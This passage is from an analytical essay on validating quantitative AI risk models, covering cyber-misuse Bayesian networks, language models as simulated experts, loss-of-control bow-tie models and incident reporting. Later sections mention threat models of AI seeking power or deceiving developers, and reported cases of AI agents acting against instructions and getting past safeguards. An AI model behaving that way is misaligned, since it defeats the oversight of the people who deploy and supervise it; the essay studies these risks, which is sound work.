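Estimating the effect of AI took far more expert time. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. They had to give a range and a reason for each guess, then discuss their guesses with the others and revise them. For the other eight models, the team asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts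 with different backgrounds. One human expert looked through all its answers for implausible values.

### How human and machine estimates differed

Murray and colleagues compared a language model's estimates with those of human experts for the ransomware model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

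The network multiplies its factors, so such gaps compound. If the language model's estimates of three factors are each 70% lower than the human experts', its expected loss is 0.3³ = 0.027 times theirs, or about 1/37. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase due to AI could be more than ten times the language model's.

The language model's answers also failed a consistency check. The team told the model to assume that an AI system able to solve a hard task could solve every easier one too, so the estimated loss should never fall as the tasks get harder. The human experts' total estimated loss rose steadily with difficulty, but the model's sometimes fell. This check resembles the first axiom of the three-axiom test, and it exposed a problem either in the answers or in the team's ranking of the tasks. The human experts may have been more consistent partly because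 they saw all the tasks at once, which made it easy to keep their numbers in order.

In two models, one of espionage by governments and one of ransomware attacks on large companies, giving attackers the AI systems of 2025 reduced the expected loss. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder the attackers, but skilled attackers could stop using a tool that did not help.

Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Some baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, and the language model often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. For example, a baseline with a most likely value of 100 and a range from 10 to 1,000 has a mean of 235. Replacing it with a most likely value of 120 and a range from 60 to 180 lowers the mean by almost half, to 120, even though the most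 likely value is 20% higher.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. Their warning should probably also cover comparisons between the nine models, since espionage may look like a low priority partly because of the shape of its ranges.

### Whether language models can stand in for experts

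Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models as estimators more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the other agents' scores. With two leading language models, the average error on three benchmarks was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

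This is an out-of-sample test with a simple baseline, which the four studies of ship accidents did not report. But a panel that can predict benchmark scores may not be able to predict how many criminals will use AI. The panellists were also overconfident, if their ranges are taken at face value, because the ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with other language models. Again, the panels' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities but further off for counts. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases than the human experts for the more capable AI systems, whereas SaferAI's language model had tended to predict smaller ones. Users therefore cannot correct such estimates by scaling them all up.

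The repeat also showed that one question was badly worded. The briefing gave a ransom of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The human experts estimated the size of a payment, but most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. They found the ambiguity by investigating a disagreement, so they would have missed a question that humans and models misread in the same way.

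In a panel of experts simulated by language models, using several models adds more variety than simulating more experts. In the first round, answers from different experts simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while answers from the same expert simulated by different models differed by 4.8 points. After the panellists had seen a summary of one another's answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points.

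Even agreement between many language models is weak evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk considers the models' answers unlikely to be independent judgements, because they probably echo training data that include published expert surveys.

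Language models still appeal to risk modellers because human experts are scarce and expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants wanted more research on language models for this reason, despite doubts about their validity.

### Berkeley's plan for cyber risk thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds at which a system's hacking ability would require extra safeguards, but many depend on vague words such as "meaningful" or "significant". In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to make these thresholds more precise. A network could combine test results, incident data and expert opinion, and its final node could have states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. They use a case study of phishing to show how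 to choose the variables.

Jackson and colleagues leave validation to future research. They write that fitting the network to data or asking experts whether they broadly agree with it will not be enough, and suggest adapting Pitchforth and Mengersen's seven validity tests. Their version of predictive validity is stricter than in many ship papers because it tests whether the network correctly predicts new incidents from earlier data. The test would also need cases without incidents, as it would for ship accidents.

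They support their proposal by citing Bayesian networks for ships and chemical plants, including the work of Vojković and colleagues, as successful uses of the method where data are scarce. But few of those networks have been tested against outcomes, so they are much better precedents for building a network than for using one to decide whether a risk is tolerable.

### Two models of losing control

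Pilditch's essay *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* describes a Bayesian network of 11 true-or-false statements, ending in a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Five of the statements have no parents. For two of these, Pilditch draws on analyses by Carlsmith and Cotra, giving a 65% probability that human-level general AI will be feasible and affordable by 2070 and the same probability that someone will have a workable design. The probabilities for the other three are mainly Pilditch's own judgement, such as a 20% chance that the systems around the AI would be vulnerable enough for it to cause a catastrophe.

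For each year, a simulation draws 10,000 sets of inputs from distributions around these figures. It gives a probability of catastrophe of 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.53% by 2100, with a standard deviation of 4.32 points. These standard deviations depend on how uncertain Pilditch assumed the inputs to be. All five starting probabilities have the same standard deviation in 2070, 14.16 points, whether they come from published analyses or from Pilditch's judgement.

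The essay warns that ignoring shared causes leads to overconfidence, but the network still treats feasibility and design as independent, which gives a probability of 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 that both are true. If they always occurred together because the same investment drove both, the probability would be 0.65. The analyses by Carlsmith and Cotra also date from 2020 and 2021, so the estimates do not reflect later progress in AI.

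A bow-tie model from June 2026 covers a broader event, the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070, and gives it a higher probability, with a median of 12.8%. Its inputs come from the same kind of expert literature, though it is not a Bayesian network. The model has six threats, such as an AI that seeks power or deceives its developers, and each threat has two or three barriers. It multiplies the probability of each threat by the probability that all its barriers fail, then adds up the six results.

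The 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4% is implausibly narrow for such an uncertain event. The simulation drew the inputs independently, so a high value for one threat tended to cancel out a low value for another. The model's sensitivity analysis gives a wider range, from 8.2% with all six threats at their lowest probabilities to 17.9% with all six at their highest. This range is more realistic because experts who are too optimistic about one threat are probably too optimistic about others, but it still assumes that the barriers work as expected.

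The model's average severity of 1.85, on a scale from 1 to 10, also seems to be mislabelled. The paper presents it as the average for cases in which people have already lost control, and concludes that later barriers would prevent most of the harm. But the formula also multiplies by the probability of losing control. Without that factor, the score would be about 6 even with the lowest barrier failure rates (0.4) and severity ratings (7) in the stated ranges.

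A newer model uses incident reports, which have the same weakness as accident databases that leave out safe voyages. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract hazards and risk levels from news about AI incidents. In one example, a third of the reports on facial recognition describe an "unacceptable" risk as defined by EU law. This is a share of news stories, not the probability that a facial recognition system causes harm. The paper checks the extraction against 100 hand-labelled news items, which tests whether the software extracts the information correctly but not whether the model can predict incidents.

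### The checks side by side

The table groups the checks on the four main models by the kinds of check that engineers use for plants and ships. A dash means no known check of that kind.

| Model | Sensitivity analysis | Expert review | Comparison with records | Held-back data | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, cyber misuse | Yes | One expert for each baseline, one for all machine estimates | – | Only for language models predicting benchmark scores | Partial, for one of nine models |
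| Berkeley, cyber thresholds | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | – | – |
| Pilditch, misaligned AI | Simulation of uncertain inputs | – | – | – | – |
| Bow-tie, loss of control | Yes | – | – | – | – |

The replication in the first row is only partial because Lorenz and Fritz reused SaferAI's choice of factors and its briefing. They could show that other estimators give different numbers, but not whether another team would have built a different model. Fritz is also a co-author of SaferAI's report. Pilditch has published the network's code, so a replication would be fairly easy.

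SaferAI's main sensitivity analysis divides the increase in expected loss among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. In the invented example, where the loss rose ninefold, the tripled success rate accounts for log 3 / log 9 = 50% of the increase, the doubled number of attackers for 32% and the greater damage for 18%. These shares could help a defender decide what to work on, but, like a pass on the three-axiom test, they provide no evidence about the size of the loss.

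None of the four models has been compared with later records. SaferAI used past attacks to set its baselines, so those attacks cannot also test them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe SaferAI's method as "validated through extensive application" to cyberattacks. Applying the method nine times shows that it is practicable but not that its predictions are accurate. They also acknowledge that the scarcity of data on harm from AI makes such models hard to validate empirically. SaferAI has said publicly that it has yet to validate its models against real incidents and plans to do so.

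### Breaking a risk down or asking about it directly

SaferAI argues that its models are useful even if the first numbers are wrong. Publishing an estimate for every factor lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which a verdict such as "significant risk" does not. The misread ransom question supports this, since Lorenz and Fritz could trace the disagreement to a single factor. Numbers are also easier to refute. The methodology paper gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly statistics show no increase, its builders know they have to review it.

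The alternative is to ask experts directly about the outcome, without having them estimate the steps in between. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did this with 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models acquired certain abilities.

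In an online exchange with SaferAI, a critic argued that asking experts directly would probably give better estimates of cyber risk too, because they could then use everything they knew about an AI system, whereas SaferAI's models represent it only by its benchmark scores. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its approach, and said that some of its experts had found the benchmark tasks irrelevant to the steps they were estimating.

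Among SaferAI's nine risk models, the one for phishing showed the largest increase in risk with the AI systems of 2025, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The language model's explanations for its estimates cited what AI can already do in this area, so the benchmark scores probably contributed little to the estimates.

The critic's other main objection was that the factors affect one another. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences. Suppose there is an even chance of 500 attacks costing $5 million each or 100 attacks costing $1 million each. The expected loss is ($2,500 million + $100 million) / 2 = $1,300 million. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average cost gives only 300 × $3 million = $900 million. Better defences could instead make this method overstate the expected loss. SaferAI accepted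 that its models leave out such effects, but replied that including them would require experts to estimate even more numbers.

SaferAI also defended narrow questions by saying that experts find them easier to answer and agree on. The critic gave this agreement little weight, and argued that experts who agree on every factor but disagree about the total must disagree about how the factors combine. That disagreement does not show up in the network because its builders chose the structure. SaferAI answered that experts asked a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, so nobody can tell what they disagree about.

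The ASSURANCE exercise partly supports both sides. Some of the disagreement between teams came from defining the same accident differently, which is the problem SaferAI hopes to avoid, but the most extreme estimate came from a team that had split an accident into separate causes.

SaferAI cited three studies, published between 1988 and 1996, as evidence that breaking a question down improves experts' estimates, but said the studies might not apply to models like its own. It would like to ask experts the whole question as well as its parts, and use the direct answers to correct its models, but it has not yet had the time, or the money to pay the experts.

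## Evidence that would justify trust in a network of AI catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can compare a model's prediction of one with the outcome. The 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* did not agree on what other standard of validation would be enough, but the paper argues that the standard depends on how the model is used. A model might be good enough for choosing between safeguards but not for enforcing a limit on risk.

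The participants thought two checks were promising: sensitivity analysis, and testing whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. Neither check shows whether the model's overall estimate is right. The participants also suggested testing parts of a model against experiments, and listing its assumptions with the evidence for each so that modellers notice when an assumption goes out of date. These suggestions are more useful because they use information from outside the model.

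### Six factors, each known to within a factor of two

Suppose a network multiplies six factors and gets a yearly probability of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000. Each factor could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. Errors in multiplied factors add up on a logarithmic scale, where the typical sum of six independent errors is √6 = 2.45 times as large as one error. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 2^2.45 = 5.5, which gives a range of about 1 in 55,000 to 1 in 1,800.

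If all six errors are in the same direction, the factor is 2⁶ = 64, and the range runs from 1 in 640,000 to 1 in 156. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the factor is 2^√(6 + 30ρ). A correlation of 0.2 doubles the factor from 5.5 to 11, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 24.

Experts' errors on different factors probably go in the same direction. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so experts who underestimate the system will underestimate several factors at once. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, most current models nevertheless assume that their factors are independent. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by making their factors depend on benchmark scores, but this does not help if the experts misjudge what a high score means for real attacks, because that mistake affects every factor.

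Leaving out a route to catastrophe can only lower a network's estimate of the total probability. If the network covers one of four equally likely routes, the true probability is about four times the estimate, even if the six factors are accurate. Workshop participants suspected that many current models give only a lower bound for this reason.

Finally, even factors that were right when the experts estimated them may now be out of date. If better AI has since doubled each one, the answer is now 64 times too low. SaferAI's figures for "current" AI date from October 2025, when its reference systems solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Better defences would have the opposite effect, but SaferAI left them out of its models because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

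### Results that would count against a network

A test is worth little unless the modellers say beforehand what result would count against their model. The table lists suggested results of this sort for five kinds of evidence and three uses.

| Evidence | Ranking safeguards | Triggering a threshold | Stating an absolute probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of intermediate events | A lower-ranked safeguard prevents more attacks | Losses repeatedly exceed the forecast upper limit | Intermediate events are far more or less common than forecast |
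| Experts scored on known answers | The best scorers reverse the order | The best scorers put the risk on the other side of the limit | True answers often fall outside the experts' ranges |
| Independent teams modelling one scenario | The teams rank the safeguards differently | The teams put the risk on opposite sides of the limit | The teams' ranges do not overlap |
| Rival structures | A plausible extra arrow changes the order | A plausible extra arrow moves the risk across the limit | A plausible extra arrow moves the estimate outside its range |
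| Simple baseline | Experts who rank the safeguards directly do as well | A benchmark score alone gives equally good warnings | Experts who forecast directly do as well on intermediate events |

### Ranking safeguards

A network that only multiplies its factors can rank safeguards correctly even if its estimate of total harm is badly wrong. Suppose one safeguard cuts the number of attacks by 30% and another cuts their success rate by 50%. The second safeguard prevents more harm whatever the other factors are, so a 64-fold error in the total does not affect the ranking. The ranking depends on whether the 30% and the 50% are right.

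Experiments can provide some of this evidence. AI developers already run uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task such as hacking when they can use an AI system. Suppose a network implies that AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 30%. In a trial with 50 novices using AI, about 15 should succeed. If only 7 did, this would count strongly against the network, because the probability of 7 or fewer successes would be below 1% if the network were right. Repeating the trial with a safeguard switched on would test the safeguard's effect, although volunteers may give up sooner than criminals.

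Safeguards are harder to rank when they act on different routes to harm. Suppose a network estimates yearly losses of $100 million from phishing and $60 million from ransomware. A safeguard that halves phishing losses would save $50 million, and one that cuts ransomware losses by 70% would save $42 million. But if ransomware losses are actually $120 million, the ransomware safeguard would save $84 million and rank first. Even one year of recorded losses for each route would help.

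*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* treats it as a good sign when models rank safeguards in the same order, even if their overall estimates differ. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more safeguards to rank. Two teams ranking three safeguards at random would agree one time in six, but with five safeguards they would agree one time in 120. The agreement counts only if each team chose its own variables and arrows.

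Experts may also be more willing to make relative judgements. *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft* (Goossens, Cooke and colleagues) describes a study of waste landfills in which experts were reluctant to estimate the probability of individual failures, saying there was too little field evidence, so the researchers asked which failures were more likely than others. Comparing every pair among 20 items takes 190 judgements, and the answers can be checked for consistency. But the method gives no measure of uncertainty, so it cannot show whether two safeguards are too close to rank.

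Scored experts are useful for ranking but not essential. Trials of the safeguards and a few independently built models would be enough for many decisions.

### Triggering a threshold

A regulator might require extra safeguards once the expected yearly loss from one kind of attack passes $1 billion. For ransomware attacks on small companies using 2025 AI systems, SaferAI's simulated experts put the most likely yearly loss at $103 million, with a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The most likely figure is about a tenth of the threshold, but the top of the range is well above it, so the regulator would have to decide beforehand which figure to compare with the threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that thresholds may need upper-bound estimates. A model that leaves out routes to harm is poorly suited to producing such estimates.

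Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with computer simulations of rare events. In *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2024) propose that analysts add up all the important sources of uncertainty and compare the result with criteria fixed in advance. They would accept a simulation if the estimated risk, including the uncertainty, stays safely within the regulator's limit.

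Suppose the limit in the six-factor example is 1 in 1,000 a year. If the errors are independent, the highest plausible probability is 1 in 1,800 and the network passes, but if they are all in the same direction, it is 1 in 156 and the network fails. The decision therefore depends on whether the modellers can show that their errors are close to independent. The method of Bui and colleagues also requires analysts to identify every important source of uncertainty, which is much harder for AI than for a fire in a reactor building.

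Dated forecasts would test the upper limits directly. Each time a developer releases a more capable system, modellers could publish a 95% upper limit on recorded losses over the following year. A forecast would fail if losses exceeded its limit. If ten such forecasts were sound and independent, the chance of three or more failures would be about 1%. A single surprise could cause several failures in a row, so three failures would be somewhat weaker evidence against the forecasts than the 1% figure suggests. The scoring would also need to penalise overly high limits, because a modeller who always named $1 trillion would never fail.

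For this use, rival models can disagree on the size of the loss, but their estimates should cross the limit at about the same level of AI ability. If one model's estimate crosses it now and another's only when AI can solve every task in the benchmark, a regulator has no good basis for choosing when to require extra safeguards.

The simple alternative to a network is a rule that requires action when a system passes a certain test, and AI companies already use such rules. A network is worth the extra work only if it gives earlier warnings or fewer false alarms than a rule does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that test scores measure a source of risk and not the risk itself. It lists validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk as a priority for future research. Until those links exist, a network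 that converts test scores into losses in dollars may be no more accurate than the scores alone.

### Scoring experts for an absolute probability

An absolute probability requires the strongest evidence, and for AI it depends heavily on expert judgement. Roger Cooke's method tests the experts. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also control questions on similar subjects, whose true answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

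With 20 control questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four intervals. Suppose an overconfident expert has 5 in each. The method compares the observed shares s with the expected shares p by calculating

2 × 20 × sum of s × ln(s/p) = 20.4.

Under a standard statistical test, a well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about once in 7,000 times, so the calibration score is 0.00014. An expert with counts of exactly 1, 9, 9 and 1 would score 1. The final weights combine this score with a reward for narrow ranges, so the overconfident expert would have almost no influence on the result.

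The method is practical. Goossens and colleagues report that studies have used between four and 20 experts and taken between one person-month and one person-year. SaferAI's nine human experts also gave ranges, but the team had no true answers to compare them with. It could only check whether experts far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they should if they knew their views were unusual. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the true value.

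Control questions for AI risk could cover next year's number of ransomware victims, the share who will pay, or the result of an unpublished uplift study. Good scores would be a reason to trust an expert on the parts of a network that deal with such quantities. They would be weaker evidence that the expert can judge whether people will lose control of AI, because none of the control questions resembles that event.

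Some forecasts of catastrophe have dates. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% probability, the chance of none occurring would be 0.9¹⁸ = 15%. If they all had the same cause, and so occurred together or not at all, it would be 90%. Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence against the experts' forecasts.

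Comparing estimates from independent teams could show that a probability is unreliable, but not that it is right. If two estimates of the probability of the same event differ 64-fold, at least one is wrong by a factor of 8 or more. The existing models of losing control can't be compared this way because they cover different events. A useful exercise would give every team the same event and date and leave the other choices to them. It would also include experts who estimate the probability directly, without a network.

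Even a network that did well on all of this would have untested steps just before the catastrophe. Its builders would need to give a range for the probability of catastrophe that allows for the estimates for those steps all being too high or all being too low.

### Testing the cyber models on recorded losses

The cyber models are the easiest to test because cybercrime happens every day. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated that the most likely loss from ransomware attacks on small companies would rise from $103 million to $196 million once AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. The human experts estimated a much larger increase. Researchers could find out which of these tasks the AI systems available to criminals can now solve, look up each panel's estimate for that level of capability, and compare it with actual losses.

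The yearly total loss is a poor test of these predictions. At the higher level of AI ability, the simulated experts' 90% range runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion and overlaps with most of the range for 2025, so a recorded loss of $200 million would fit both. Predictions about growth are easier to refute. If losses only doubled when the human experts had expected a twentyfold rise, the experts would have been badly wrong.

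Worldwide figures are also too coarse. Before adding the effect of AI, SaferAI assumed 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attacks a year, with a success rate of 6.4% and a cost of about $0.8 million per success, or $102 million in total. Only about $21 million of this is ransom; the rest is recovery costs. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, first put worldwide ransoms for 2024 at $813 million and later raised the figure to $892 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. This $79 million correction is almost four times the ransoms in SaferAI's scenario, so a doubling of those ransoms would go unnoticed in the worldwide total. SaferAI had also used the $813 million figure to check that its numbers were plausible, so it can't serve as a new test.

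The 2025 ransomware results show why each factor needs its own comparison. The number of claimed attacks rose by 50%, but total ransoms fell to about $820 million. The share of victims who paid dropped from 63% to 29%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. A model that correctly predicted more attacks could therefore have been wrong about total ransoms for reasons unrelated to AI. SaferAI's assumption that 30% of victims pay was close to the 2025 figure, but it came partly from earlier Chainalysis data.

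SaferAI published its models in December 2025, so 2026 is the first full year that can fairly test them. The phishing model is a good one to test because it predicted the largest increase from the AI systems of 2025. It covers criminals who break into a company's email and redirect its payments. The FBI recorded $3 billion in losses from this type of fraud in 2025. If recorded losses are no higher in 2026, that will count against the model unless there is evidence that companies' defences improved or that fewer victims reported their losses.

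It will remain hard to tell how much of any increase is due to AI. In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time and found 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Those losses were about 4% of the total reported for all cybercrime. The true share is probably higher because many victims cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

### What incident reports can establish

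Reports of AI agents acting against their instructions are the closest thing to accident records for models of losing control of AI. OpenAI had published 19 such cases by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

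These cases are a poor basis for estimating a trend. The number of published cases would have risen that autumn even if agents had behaved no worse, because OpenAI had only recently started publishing reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The 19 cases are probably also incomplete. By September 26 the company had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). A single incident can affect several organisations, so the two figures may be compatible, but nobody outside the company can check.

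New laws should improve the incident record. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. California's law defines catastrophic risks as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Modellers could adopt this definition so that different networks would at least estimate the same event. To calculate incident rates, they would also need to know how many tasks AI agents complete. If reports rise fivefold while agents complete ten times as many tasks, the rate of reports per task has halved.

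Workshop participants also wanted an independent body to collect reports, as NASA does for aviation, because companies hesitate to share data with regulators. Legal protection for people who report in good faith would make the counts more complete.

An analyst could learn little about the rate of catastrophes from a count of incidents alone, even a complete one. Suppose developers report 100 incidents in a year and none becomes a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, the probability that an incident becomes one is probably below 3%, which gives an upper limit of 3 catastrophes a year. With 1,000 incidents, the limit per incident would be 0.3%, but the yearly limit would still be 3. The analyst could get the same yearly limit just from knowing that the year had no catastrophes.

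Reports are much more informative if they describe how many safeguards each incident got past. Suppose 10 of the 100 incidents get past one safeguard, and one of those gets past another. This would support a network that gives each safeguard a 10% chance of failing. If the same pattern held for four safeguards, an incident would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past them all. But this assumes that an AI system that has evaded two safeguards is no better than others at evading the next, which is doubtful if it evaded them because it was unusually capable.

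Such reports can also be evidence against an assumption. Suppose a network assumes that a developer discovers 99% of incidents within a month. If OpenAI took more than a month to discover both critical cases, then at least 2 of its 19 published cases were discovered late. If the assumption were right, the probability of at least 2 late discoveries in 19 cases would be only about 1.5%. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so they are not a fair sample, but a modeller who had made the assumption should reconsider it.

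### Whether decisions can wait for validation

Supporters of AI risk models argue that regulators and developers have to make decisions now. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers build the models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that the aim is reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not perfect prediction. Whoever approves a new AI system without a model still judges its risk, usually without writing that judgement down.

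The opposing worry is that people will trust a number more than the evidence behind it justifies. Workshop participants warned that detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. People can easily repeat SaferAI's figure of $103 million without the warning that comes with it. A regulator who sees that the figure is below a limit may stop asking about the routes the model leaves out.

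How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly probability of a $1 trillion loss. If it costs $500,000 a year, it is worth having as long as the probability without it is above 1 in a million. In the six-factor example, even the lowest figure, 1 in 640,000, is above this, so a regulator could require the safeguard without waiting for better evidence. If it costs $50 million a year, the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000, the same as the network's estimate. The true probability could easily be higher or lower, so the regulator cannot tell from the network whether the safeguard is worth the money.
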